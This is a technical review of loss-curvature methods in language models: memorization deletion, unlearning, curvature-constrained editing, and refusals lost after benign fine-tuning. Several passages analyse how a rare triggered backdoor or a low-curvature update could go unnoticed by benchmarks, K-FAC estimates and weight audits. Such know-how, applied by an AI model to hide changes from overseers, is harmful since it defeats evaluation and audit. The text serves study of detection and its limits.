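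If α = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and each eigenvalue is 0.61 times the one before, then after 50 steps the error along the first eigenvector is nearly zero, while the error along the twentieth has shrunk by only 0.2%. The predictions move fast in a few directions and hardly at all in the others, so runs with different starting weights look alike.

Mao and colleagues find that the dimension of the path depends on how steeply the data's eigenvalues fall, how large the true weights are compared with the random initial ones, and how many steps the training takes. If the true weights are more than about nine times as large as the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance over a broad range of slopes and training times.

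Deep networks are not linear, but the linear models that the group trained on CIFAR-10 followed a path quite similar to theirs, even though the linear models never fitted the data perfectly. Sloppy inputs may not be essential for a low-dimensional path. In the 2023 experiments, small networks trained on non-sloppy synthetic data also followed one, at least when they all started near the point of equal probabilities, so the common starting point is part of the explanation.

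The linear model also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights mainly along the stiff directions of the fine-tuning data, because each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to w. Components of w along the sloppy directions of that data stay close to their initial values. A benchmark will fail to detect such an update only if the stiff directions of the fine-tuning data are sloppy on the benchmark's inputs.

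Networks that follow the shared path can still have different weights and behave differently on other inputs. Mao and colleagues found that no small set of dimensions could describe the weights of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison of predictions also averages over a fixed set of images, so a sharp disagreement on one image in 50,000 would barely change the average. The average excludes any image outside the dataset, such as one with a hidden pattern that triggers a planted behavior.

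### Estimating the spectra of language models

A language model's full Fisher matrix is too large to store, but Lanczos methods need only its product with a vector v. For the Hessian H, two gradients of the loss L suffice:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)] / 2h, where h is a small number.

For the Fisher matrix, the product is the average of s(sᵀv) over the gradients s. The algorithm starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix, removes the components along the vectors it already has, rescales the remainder to length 1, and repeats. After m steps, this yields an m by m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the most extreme eigenvalues of the original matrix. *WinQ* (2026) describes estimating the whole spectrum by combining results from several random starting vectors, and applies the method to the loss Hessian of language models using 200,000 tokens of training text.

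Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended this to an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. They ran ten Lanczos steps, which from one starting vector yield ten estimated eigenvalues for 120 billion dimensions. Ten estimates can locate extreme eigenvalues but can't resolve those near zero, which are the ones that matter for hiding a change. The estimated spectrum included very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev interpret these as a sign that the model had not memorized the test text, because the loss could still fall steeply. A Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so this spectrum can't substitute for a Fisher spectrum.

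Rounding errors limit the number of steps because they gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the same eigenvalue then appears repeatedly as a "ghost". For this reason, *HessFormer* (2025) could take only about ten steps when estimating the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) avoids the problem by removing each new vector's components along all the earlier ones, which requires storing them all. The estimated spectrum also depends on h. When Granziol and Juarev analyzed Pythia-160M, a small open model, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly for h between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 or 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

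Evidence that language models are sloppy in the strict sense is thinner than for image networks. Granziol and Juarev mention that Tang and colleagues reported power-law Hessian spectra in 2025, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. A power-law spectrum has a long tail, but its eigenvalues are not spread evenly across orders of magnitude. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the first thousand span three orders of magnitude, and nine-tenths of them lie in the lowest of the three. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and linked their leading Fisher eigenvalues to the statistics of language, much as the leading eigenvalues of image networks have been linked to the statistics of images. But that Fisher matrix measures sensitivity to the internal signals used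 to predict the next token, not to the model's weights.

### Low rank and small gradients by construction

Another way to estimate a Fisher spectrum is to collect N gradient vectors as the columns of a matrix A. The matrix AAᵀ/N approximates the Fisher matrix F, and its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of AᵀA/N, which is only N by N. Bauer and colleagues computed ten gradients for each of 1,500 images, one per class, giving 15,000 vectors.

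An estimate built from N vectors has rank at most N, so at least 255,000 of the 270,000 eigenvalues in Bauer's estimate had to be zero for any network. Bauer's group therefore added more images until the shape of the spectrum stopped changing. For a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 gradients, a random update has only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in the space that the gradients span. Finding that a fine-tuning update lies almost entirely in the "flat" directions of such an estimate is therefore uninformative unless noticeably less of a random update of the same length lies in those directions.

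Random projection saves memory by replacing each gradient with k random combinations of its entries. It preserves each inner product in AᵀA to within roughly 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths. With k = 10,000, the error is about 1% of that product, which can obscure small eigenvalues. The rank of the approximated matrix also can't exceed k.

The empirical Fisher, which uses the given labels instead of the model's own probabilities, can make directions look flat for a different reason. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to the correct one of two answers. With respect to the model's score for the correct answer, the log-probability of that answer has a slope of 0.01, and the log-probability of the wrong answer has a slope of −0.99. The true Fisher weights the squared slopes by the model's probabilities, which gives 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0099. The empirical Fisher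 uses only the squared slope for the correct answer, 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. The two agree when averaged over new questions, where such a model should be wrong about 1% of the time. On examples the model has memorized, the empirical Fisher is close to zero, so any update appears to barely change the model's behavior. The true Fisher also shrinks as the model becomes more certain, but more slowly.

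Mao found that the two spectra nearly coincided on MNIST with correct labels, so the gap does not always appear. But the experiment with random labels used the empirical Fisher, and Mao multiplied the spectrum for correct labels by ten million before plotting it beside the others. The better fit to correct labels probably explains some of that difference in scale.

### Layer-by-layer estimates and Kronecker factors

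Many practical methods treat each layer separately and ignore how changes in different layers interact. Granziol and Juarev tested this on Qwen-0.6B, a small open language model, by multiplying random vectors by the full Hessian and by its single-layer blocks. The products from the blocks had an average relative error of 0.94, when answering zero would give an error of 1. For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code, the error was 1.21, and the two sets of products pointed in almost unrelated directions. Numerical noise may explain part of the DeepSeek result, because the products were only about 0.004 in size, and Granziol and Juarev estimate typical errors in 16-bit arithmetic at 0.01. A random vector spreads its length over all the layers, so the test is weak evidence of how well a block captures the stiffest directions within its own layer.

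Even one layer's block is usually too big. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) shrinks it by using the form of the gradient. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, the gradient with respect to W for one example is ghᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The layer's Fisher block is the average of (ggᵀ) ⊗ (hhᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

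F_layer ≈ average(ggᵀ) ⊗ average(hhᵀ).

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the approximation reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. Each of its eigenvalues is the product of an eigenvalue of the first factor and an eigenvalue of the second. A direction therefore counts as sloppy if the layer's inputs seldom point that way, if the corresponding output has little effect, or both.

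For the larger MNIST network, Mao found that K-FAC reproduced the Hessian's eigenvalues well but had quite different eigenvectors. The Fisher matrix had different eigenvalues from the Hessian, but its eigenvectors overlapped strongly with the Hessian's. K-FAC may therefore be useful for estimating how many directions are sloppy but unreliable for identifying them.

Averaging the two parts separately is exact only if the sizes of g and h are unrelated, and a hidden behavior could easily violate that. For example, a trigger might occur in one input out of 1,000. On that input, h has a component of 1 along one direction and g has a component of 1 along another, and both components are zero on every other input. The true curvature for the weight change that links these directions is 0.001. K-FAC multiplies 0.001 by 0.001 and gets one millionth, which is a thousand times too small, even though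 the trigger was in the reference data.

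## Memorized text in the low-curvature directions of OLMo-2

K-FAC can make large errors, but it is accurate enough to separate much of a language model's memorized text from its other abilities. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) showed this on OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training data are public. Memorized passages make a good test case because being able to recite one helps on almost no other input.

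The group found such passages by giving the 7-billion-parameter model 64 tokens from a training document and checking whether it predicted all of the next 48 correctly. They collected 1,000 passages that passed, using half to choose their method's settings and the other half for testing. They also collected 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could supply, and used these only for testing.

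### Ranking and deleting weight components

Merullo's group estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text. For each matrix W in the model's MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, they recorded the inputs h and the gradients g at the output. They computed the gradients for tokens sampled from the model's predictions, so their estimate approximates the true Fisher matrix rather than the empirical one.

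Let u_i and λ_i be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of average(ggᵀ), and v_j and μ_j those of average(hhᵀ). The weight matrix is then a sum of components:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.

K-FAC assigns component (i, j) a curvature of λ_i μ_j. The method keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for 60% of the total curvature and sets C_ij to zero for the rest.

Suppose both sets of eigenvalues are 4 and 1. The four products are 16, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 25. The top component alone has 64% of the total, which is above the 60% threshold, so the method keeps it and deletes the other three. When eigenvalues fall steeply, as they do in sloppy models, a small share of the components can reach the threshold.

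The deletion is equivalent to adding an update D with components −C_ij for the deleted pairs and zero for the rest. If K-FAC were exact, the quadratic formula would predict an increase in loss of ½ Σ λ_i μ_j C_ij², summed over the deleted pairs. "Low curvature" is relative here, because the deleted components can together hold up to 40% of the total curvature. The method also ignores the size of C_ij, so it can delete a component that the model uses heavily.

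After trying various layers and thresholds, the group edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. Activations in this part of the model already gave some reason to think the edit might work. At the input to layer 22's MLP block, memorized passages produced 23% stronger activity than ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text produced 26% stronger activity along the most curved tenth.

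### What the edited model lost

The group compared the deletion with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet, which needs a list of passages to forget, trains a mask that switches off individual weights. Singular-value truncation drops the smallest terms of a matrix's singular value decomposition and uses no text to rank them.

| 7B model | Original | K-FAC deletion | Singular-value truncation | BalancedSubnet |
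|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed passages like those on its list but left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC deletion suppressed both kinds of text, although the group had not used the quotations to choose its settings. Many unrelated memorized passages therefore seem to depend on the same low-curvature part of the spectrum.

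Plain singular-value truncation did nearly as well as the K-FAC deletion on the quotations and slightly better on the other two measures. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's large singular values may line up with the directions in which its inputs vary most, in which case the weights alone would contain much of the curvature information. The two methods differed more in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 39.6% of the quotations after truncation and 27.7% after the K-FAC deletion.

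The edit was clearly detectable in the loss. It raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, which means the loss rose by log(22.84/19.04) = 0.18 nats per token. Cutting the probability of the correct token from 0.99 to 0.01 on one token in 25 would raise the loss by about the same amount.

The edit affected some benchmark scores more than others. Merullo's group reports that the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74–86% on facts recalled from memory, and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, it repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

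Averages hid much of this damage. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the mean score fell only from 49.9 to 47.5. But accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, while it rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on Boolean expressions. Changes in factual recall were just as uneven. Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on naming a company's chief executive.

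Some of the memorized text remained after the deletion. When the group shifted where the prompts began or ended, the average stretch that the edited model recited correctly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The group also expects that further training could bring memorized text back. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account from the company where the group works, describes the method as immature and sometimes heavy-handed.

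The experiment did not include a weight audit, but the way the edit was constructed implies some of what an audit would find. The edited matrices keep their full rank, so counting nonzero singular values would not reveal the edit. An auditor with the original weights could measure the length of the update and see that it was confined to three layers. If they also rebuilt the K-FAC eigenvectors from similar text, they would find a large block of coefficients close to zero, which ordinary training would be unlikely to produce.

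### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature, which seems to contradict these results. If a model has memorized a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights can ruin the recitation and steeply raise the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing the curvature for one example from the curvature averaged over many. The sharp directions differ from passage to passage, so each adds little to the average, while directions that many inputs use have high average curvature.

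Suppose a reference distribution has 100,000 inputs, and each input has a private direction in weight space with a curvature of 100 on that input and zero on all the others. Another direction is shared, with a curvature of 1 on every input. Averaged over all inputs, each private direction has a curvature of only 100/100,000 = 0.001, which is 1,000 times smaller than the shared direction's, even though it is 100 times larger on the private direction's own input. A method that deletes the directions with the lowest average curvature would therefore delete the private ones first.

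Now suppose that an update uses such a private direction to flip one answer, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.99 on a single input in 100,000 and changing nothing else. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the KL divergence on that input is

0.01 log(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.01) = 0.98 log 99 ≈ 4.5 nats.

The average over the reference distribution is 0.000045 nats, and it is the same if the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, as it might when a model forgets a memorized token. The 0.18-nat rise in OLMo-2's loss is about 4,000 times as large, because the group's deletion affected many inputs at once.

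The quadratic formula would make the flip look even smaller. The formula is most naturally applied to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which the flip moves from −4.6 to 4.6. The Fisher information at the starting point is only p(1 − p) = 0.0099, because the original model rarely gives this answer. The formula therefore gives ½ × 0.0099 × 9.19² ≈ 0.42 nats, less than a tenth of the true figure.

Enlarging the test set improves detection only slowly. If a behavior affects one input in 100,000, a random test set of 100,000 inputs misses it with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37. A 95% chance of including an affected input takes about 300,000 inputs. If the behavior affects only one input in ten million, a test set of 100,000 misses it 99% of the time.

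Even if the test includes the input, a tester who looks only at the average would see a change small enough to pass for noise. If the tester ran both models on the same inputs and sorted the differences in loss, one input would show a change of more than 4 nats and the others would show none. Real fine-tuning changes many answers a little, so the outlier would be less obvious, but the sorted list still contains information that is lost in the average.

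### Do memorized examples really have private directions?

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using networks small enough not to need K-FAC. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. They then computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer and projected the layer's weights onto the matrix's top eigenvectors.

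In the first layer, keeping about 45 eigenvectors was enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, but the network then classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as the group kept more eigenvectors, so no cut-off separated the two. Merullo's group had likewise needed known memorized passages to find which layers to edit.

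The choice of reference data also mattered. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training photographs wrong labels. When they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labeled photographs only, the top eigenvectors of a late layer favored correct labels over memorized wrong ones. When they included the mislabeled photographs, the separation weakened, and in an estimate covering the whole network it broke down. This fits the averaging argument, because examples that make up a tenth of the reference data have a non-negligible effect on the average.

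Two other measurements show that memorized examples don't always have private directions. Bernstein's group took the Fisher matrix of a single example and removed its nine stiffest directions from the weights. If every memorized example had its own directions, this would barely affect the others. For mislabeled photographs, accuracy on the wrong labels fell only from 100% to 99.8%. But removing the directions of a single noise image cut accuracy on the whole set of noise images to 75.6%, so those images must have shared some of their directions.

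The group also measured which examples contributed to each first-layer eigenvector. As expected, photographs dominated the top of the spectrum and noise images the bottom. But the ratio of contributions from mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs was constant throughout the spectrum. A mislabeled photograph still looks like a photograph, so the network presumably processes it with much of the same computation. By the same reasoning, a hidden behavior triggered by ordinary-looking text might not be confined to the bottom of the spectrum.

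Deleting flat directions can improve a model. Merullo's group trained a vision transformer to classify images, using data with 10% random labels. After they used K-FAC to find and delete flat directions in its first and last layers, the share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect in a small transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. With further training, it had begun to memorize the rules in its training set and had become worse at inferring new ones. Projecting one MLP block onto its top eigenvectors recovered about half the performance the model had lost since its best point in training.

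A linear model explains how this can happen. Each input has r useful features and d random "barcode" features, which say nothing about the correct label but let the model fit errors in its n training examples. Bernstein's group calculated that deleting the weights on the barcodes after training reduces the expected squared error on new data by

V × d/(n − r − d − 1),

where V is the variance of the label errors. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcodes, the improvement is 11% of V. With 10,000 examples it is only 1%.

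In practice nobody knows which features are barcodes, so a deletion has to rely on the eigenvalues. If the barcodes have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues can't distinguish them from a useful feature whose variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or 1.32 in the smaller example, and the deletion removes both. A similar overlap might explain why OLMo-2 lost rare facts and arithmetic along with recitation. However, Bernstein's group did not test any large language models and warns that the separation may look different in them.

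*On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in image generators. It associates the small eigenvalues of a curvature matrix for diffusion models with memorization and the large ones with generalization.

### Removing what fine-tuning taught

The OLMo-2 experiment shows that behavior can depend on low-curvature directions, but the model had learned the memorized passages during pretraining, and the edit only removed behavior. It remains open whether low-curvature directions can also hold what a model learns in fine-tuning, and whether an update can use them without raising perplexity.

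*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this with a method that removes chosen behavior while keeping the KL divergence on other text as low as possible. Let b be the gradient of the loss on the examples to forget. A small update D raises the loss on those examples by about bᵀD, and the average KL divergence on the text to preserve is ½DᵀFD. For a fixed KL divergence, the update that raises the loss most is proportional to F⁻¹b. Its component along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ is proportional to b's component divided by λ. If b is equally strong along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, the update moves 1,000 times as far along the flatter one. In practice, the method estimates F with K-FAC and adds a small constant to every eigenvalue to keep the update from becoming enormous in the flattest directions.

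McKinney and colleagues tested the method on the TOFU benchmark, in which a model first learns facts about fictitious authors through fine-tuning and then must forget some of them. A single step gave a better combination of forgetting and retained ability than earlier methods. So an update that favors low-curvature directions can alter behavior acquired in fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning weakened the removal, as Merullo's group had feared for its own method, but they could often restore it by adding the same update again.

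### Writing new answers with flat updates

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) adds behavior through fine-tuning. It estimates K-FAC curvature on Wikipedia text, then removes the high-curvature components from the gradient at every training step. Merullo's deletion also protects the components with the largest λ_i μ_j, but it sets the coefficients of the rest to zero, while CrispEdit adjusts them through training. The paper describes this as "hiding" parameter movement where it barely affects the model's capabilities.

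They taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct new answers to 3,000 factual questions from the ZsRE dataset and had another language model judge whether the edited model gave those answers. They asked each question both with and without a question-answering context around it. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of school-level math problems.

| | New answers, with context | New answers, without context | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
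|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning of one selected layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit changed thousands of answers without changing the MMLU score, which is the most direct evidence so far that fine-tuning can change chosen behavior without affecting a standard benchmark score. The other benchmark scores moved by a few points at most, with the largest drop from 58.0 to 55.0 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Even 100 reference samples were enough to preserve most of the model's abilities.

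However, MMLU is a weak test here, because ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by only 0.2 points while cutting the model's scores on instructions and math by about a third. Low curvature is also not the only way to keep benchmarks steady. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer did so without any curvature estimate, although it taught fewer of the new answers. The collapse under ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that training does not reliably find the harmless directions unless someone restricts the update.

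Ikram and colleagues project the gradient, but the update itself may still leave the low-curvature space. Adam, the most common optimizer, rescales each weight's gradient by a different amount, which can reintroduce movement in stiff directions. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by projecting the whole update, whichever optimizer is used. It discards the leading eigenvectors on both the input and output sides of each matrix. If κ is the largest curvature that remains in a layer and L is the length of the layer's update, the layer adds at most ½κL² to the average KL divergence. With κ = 0.000001 and L = 10, that is at most 0.00005 nats, about as much as the single flipped answer adds in the example above.

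The bound assumes that both K-FAC and the quadratic approximation are accurate. K-FAC can badly underestimate the curvature for a rare trigger, so the loss could increase by far more than the bound allows. Xiao's group used the method to teach models math and programming and to make them forget selected text, and reports that it balanced new and old abilities better than competing methods.

Such a strict constraint could attract an auditor's attention. Suppose the method discards a tenth of the eigenvectors on each side of a matrix. The remaining space has 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the dimensions, so a random update would have about 81% of its squared length there, while a CurvDelta update would have all of it there. An auditor with the original weights and similar reference text could notice the difference, but would learn only that someone had tried to protect the model's ordinary behavior, which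 honest developers also do.

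## Refusals lost after 100 harmless training examples

CrispEdit and CurvDelta compute which directions to avoid so that an intended change does not damage other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such protection and can unintentionally remove other behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how it removes refusals of harmful requests in two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

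They first gave each model extra safety training on harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. They trained one version, Align-256, on 256 examples and another, Align-10k, on about 10,000. Both then had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o mini. They then fine-tuned these models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, using five passes in batches of 20, for a total of only 25 weight updates.

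### Attack success and benchmark scores

The table gives the results for the Align-256 models. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and ARC-Easy of school science questions.

| | Attack success (%) | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 66.5 | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 85.7 | 52.5 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 24.5 | 67.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
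| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 58.8 | 64.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 74.0 | 85.4 | 80.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 72.4 | 70.9 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 0.1 | 74.1 | 86.8 | 83.0 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 21.2 | 71.6 | 87.5 | 78.9 |

Full fine-tuning of Llama did the most harm, but any of the three benchmarks would have revealed a problem. Training Llama with LoRA on the same 100 examples produced the clearest hidden change in these experiments. Llama then complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests, while all three benchmark scores rose. Qwen lost almost no refusals after the same training, so the effect depends on the model.

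The higher scores suggest that fine-tuning partly reversed the extra safety training, which had reduced the models' general ability. In the Llama Align-10k model, safety training had lowered ARC-Easy from 82.2 to 72.5, and LoRA on 100 examples raised it to 82.6. A developer who checked only for drops in benchmark scores would have considered this update an improvement. But attack success, which safety training had reduced from 6.2% in the original chat model to 0%, rose to 11.0% after LoRA.

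*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found an even less visible change after fine-tuning models to write SQL database queries. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success rose from 0% to 15.4%, while MMLU fell from 45.81 to 45.78, a net loss of about four questions in 14,079. In GPT-4.1, fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, attack success rose from 0% to 12.4% and MMLU fell from 86.45 to 86.40. Scores on MT-bench, a test of open-ended answers, barely moved in either model. SQL scores rose to 99.4% and 100% respectively, so a developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have had good reason to release the models.

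### How robust is the effect?

Guo's group found similar losses with Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. They also found them in a Llama model given a different kind of safety training, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Attack success on that model rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) and other earlier work attributed the lost refusals to a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. With the first method, attack success on Llama Align-256 was 54.2%, versus 83.0% with randomly chosen examples. With the second, attack success on Align-10k was higher with the low-conflict examples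 (70.6%) than with random ones (63.4%). Conflicting examples can therefore worsen the loss of refusals, but removing them does not prevent it.

*Benign Samples Matter!* reports that harmfulness also rises with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and levels off above 0.00005, the rate that Guo's group used for full fine-tuning. Their largest figures therefore come from training at a fairly high rate, which may also explain why MMLU scores fell so far. Developers have a reason to use high rates, since *DataRx* (2026) found that they generally improved accuracy on the task being taught. *DataRx* also found substantial safety losses in a Mistral model at a lower rate of 0.00002.

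The judges may also have mislabeled some answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Such errors are less likely after training on Alpaca, whose answers are ordinary prose, and least likely in the LoRA case, where general ability held up.

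The same group found that harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell. After LoRA training on tasks with checkable answers, their 8-billion-parameter models mostly ended about as safe as they began. Results also depended on the benchmark. After training on math problems, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

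The results of Guo's group also depend on the benchmark. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, fine-tuning the Align-10k model on 100 examples cut the share of attacks it resisted from 90.5% to 47.0%. The original chat model resisted 44.8%, so fine-tuning seems only to have undone the extra training. On HEx-PHI, however, attack success reached 59.6%, compared with 6.2% for the original chat model, so by that measure the model ended up less safe than it was before the extra training.

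### Why the benchmarks missed it

MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy contain almost nothing that a model should refuse. The software that Guo and colleagues used compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. A model could comply with every harmful request, or refuse every request, and still pick the right options.

Attack success gives a rough lower limit on how much the outputs changed on harmful requests. Suppose the original model always refuses, and the LoRA model refuses with an average probability of 0.755. The KL divergence per reply must then average at least

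log(1/0.755) ≈ 0.28 nats,

and more if the wording of the refusals changed too. For the fully fine-tuned model, which refused only 14.3% of the time, the minimum is 1.9 nats.

On harmful requests, the update therefore acts like a move in a stiff direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) likewise defines the loss of safety as KL divergence on the inputs used for alignment, which may differ greatly from those used for fine-tuning.

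The steady scores don't prove that the update was sloppy on the benchmark inputs. ARC-Easy rose by four points in the Align-256 model and ten in Align-10k, so many answers must have changed. KL divergence measured on those questions would have detected these changes, but not the decline in refusals, which the questions didn't test.

### Measuring the curvature of refusals

Guo's group also estimated Fisher matrices to find out why refusals are so fragile. They used 100 harmful requests from the Align-10k training set, with the refusals as the target answers, and 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset for comparison. For each weight matrix in each layer, they took the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix as its sharpness.

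Before the extra safety training, the curvature was concentrated in fewer directions for refusals than for the science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27.1% for the science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%.

The similarity of the refusals may explain part of this difference. Refusals tend to open with the same few words and make the same point, so their gradients probably have a lot in common, while answers to science questions vary. If half of the squared length of every gradient lies along one shared direction, and the other half lies along a direction unique to that example, then the shared direction has about half of the total curvature, however many examples there are. A set of equally repetitive harmless answers would be a better comparison than SciQ.

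Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the sharpness of the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the MLP block's output, by a factor of 11.2. Sharpness fell further in most of the middle layers. For a model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the last layer's sharpness by a factor of only 1.2.

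Guo and colleagues conclude from this that refusals depend on a narrow "routing" mechanism near the output, which connects recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. They argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this mechanism but leaves the recognition intact.

### Could confident refusals explain the low curvature?

The measurement used the empirical Fisher, which shrinks on answers a model has memorized. This could be a serious problem here because the target answers were refusals from the safety-training set.

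As in the earlier example with two possible answers, the empirical Fisher for every weight matrix contains the factor (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the target refusal. If safety training raises p from 0.90 to 0.99, this factor falls by two orders of magnitude, from 0.01 to 0.0001, even if the log-odds of the refusal stay just as sensitive to the weights. The true Fisher is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls only about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099. Greater confidence could therefore explain the whole drop, so the low values are weak evidence that safety training made refusals more stable.

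A change in confidence could also produce a rise as large as the last layer's, since 1 − p would only have to grow from 0.010 to 0.033. But it would multiply the curvature of every layer by the same factor, so it can't lower the sharpness of the middle layers while raising that of the last one. The localized rise is therefore better evidence than the overall drop, although it was also measured on requests from the safety-training set and may not occur on the HEx-PHI requests that the models failed on.

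Even a genuine rise in curvature would not explain why the model lost its refusals. Guo's group measured curvature after fine-tuning, so the measurement describes how easily further training could change the damaged model. Before fine-tuning, the estimated curvature was low, and the quadratic formula would have predicted little change for an update of a given length. The formula underestimated the effect of the flipped answer in the memorization example for the same reason. A test that sampled answers from the model, as Merullo and colleagues did, and used harmful requests outside the training set would avoid the memorization problem, but it would still have the limits of a local approximation.

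### Where in the network do refusals fail?

In a second set of experiments, Guo and colleagues converted the model's internal signal at the start of the reply into scores for possible first words at each layer. They defined the refusal margin as the highest score among words that indicate refusal minus the highest score among words that indicate compliance. In the Align-10k model, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher.

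*DataShield* (2026) reports compatible results. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in the models' internal signals, but the models' tendency to comply increased. Both sets of results suggest that the models can still recognize harmful requests.

Guo's group used activation patching to find out which layers cause the failure. This method copies an internal signal from one model into another during a run. Copying the last layer's output from the Align-10k model into its fine-tuned version restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The group takes this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

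The result is very little evidence of where the damage is. After the last layer, the signal passes only through a normalization step and the output matrix before it becomes word scores. If those two parts were identical in both models, the patch would restore exactly 100% of the margin, whichever layers fine-tuning had damaged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about this problem, explaining that a signal copied at a late layer already contains the results of all the earlier, undamaged layers.

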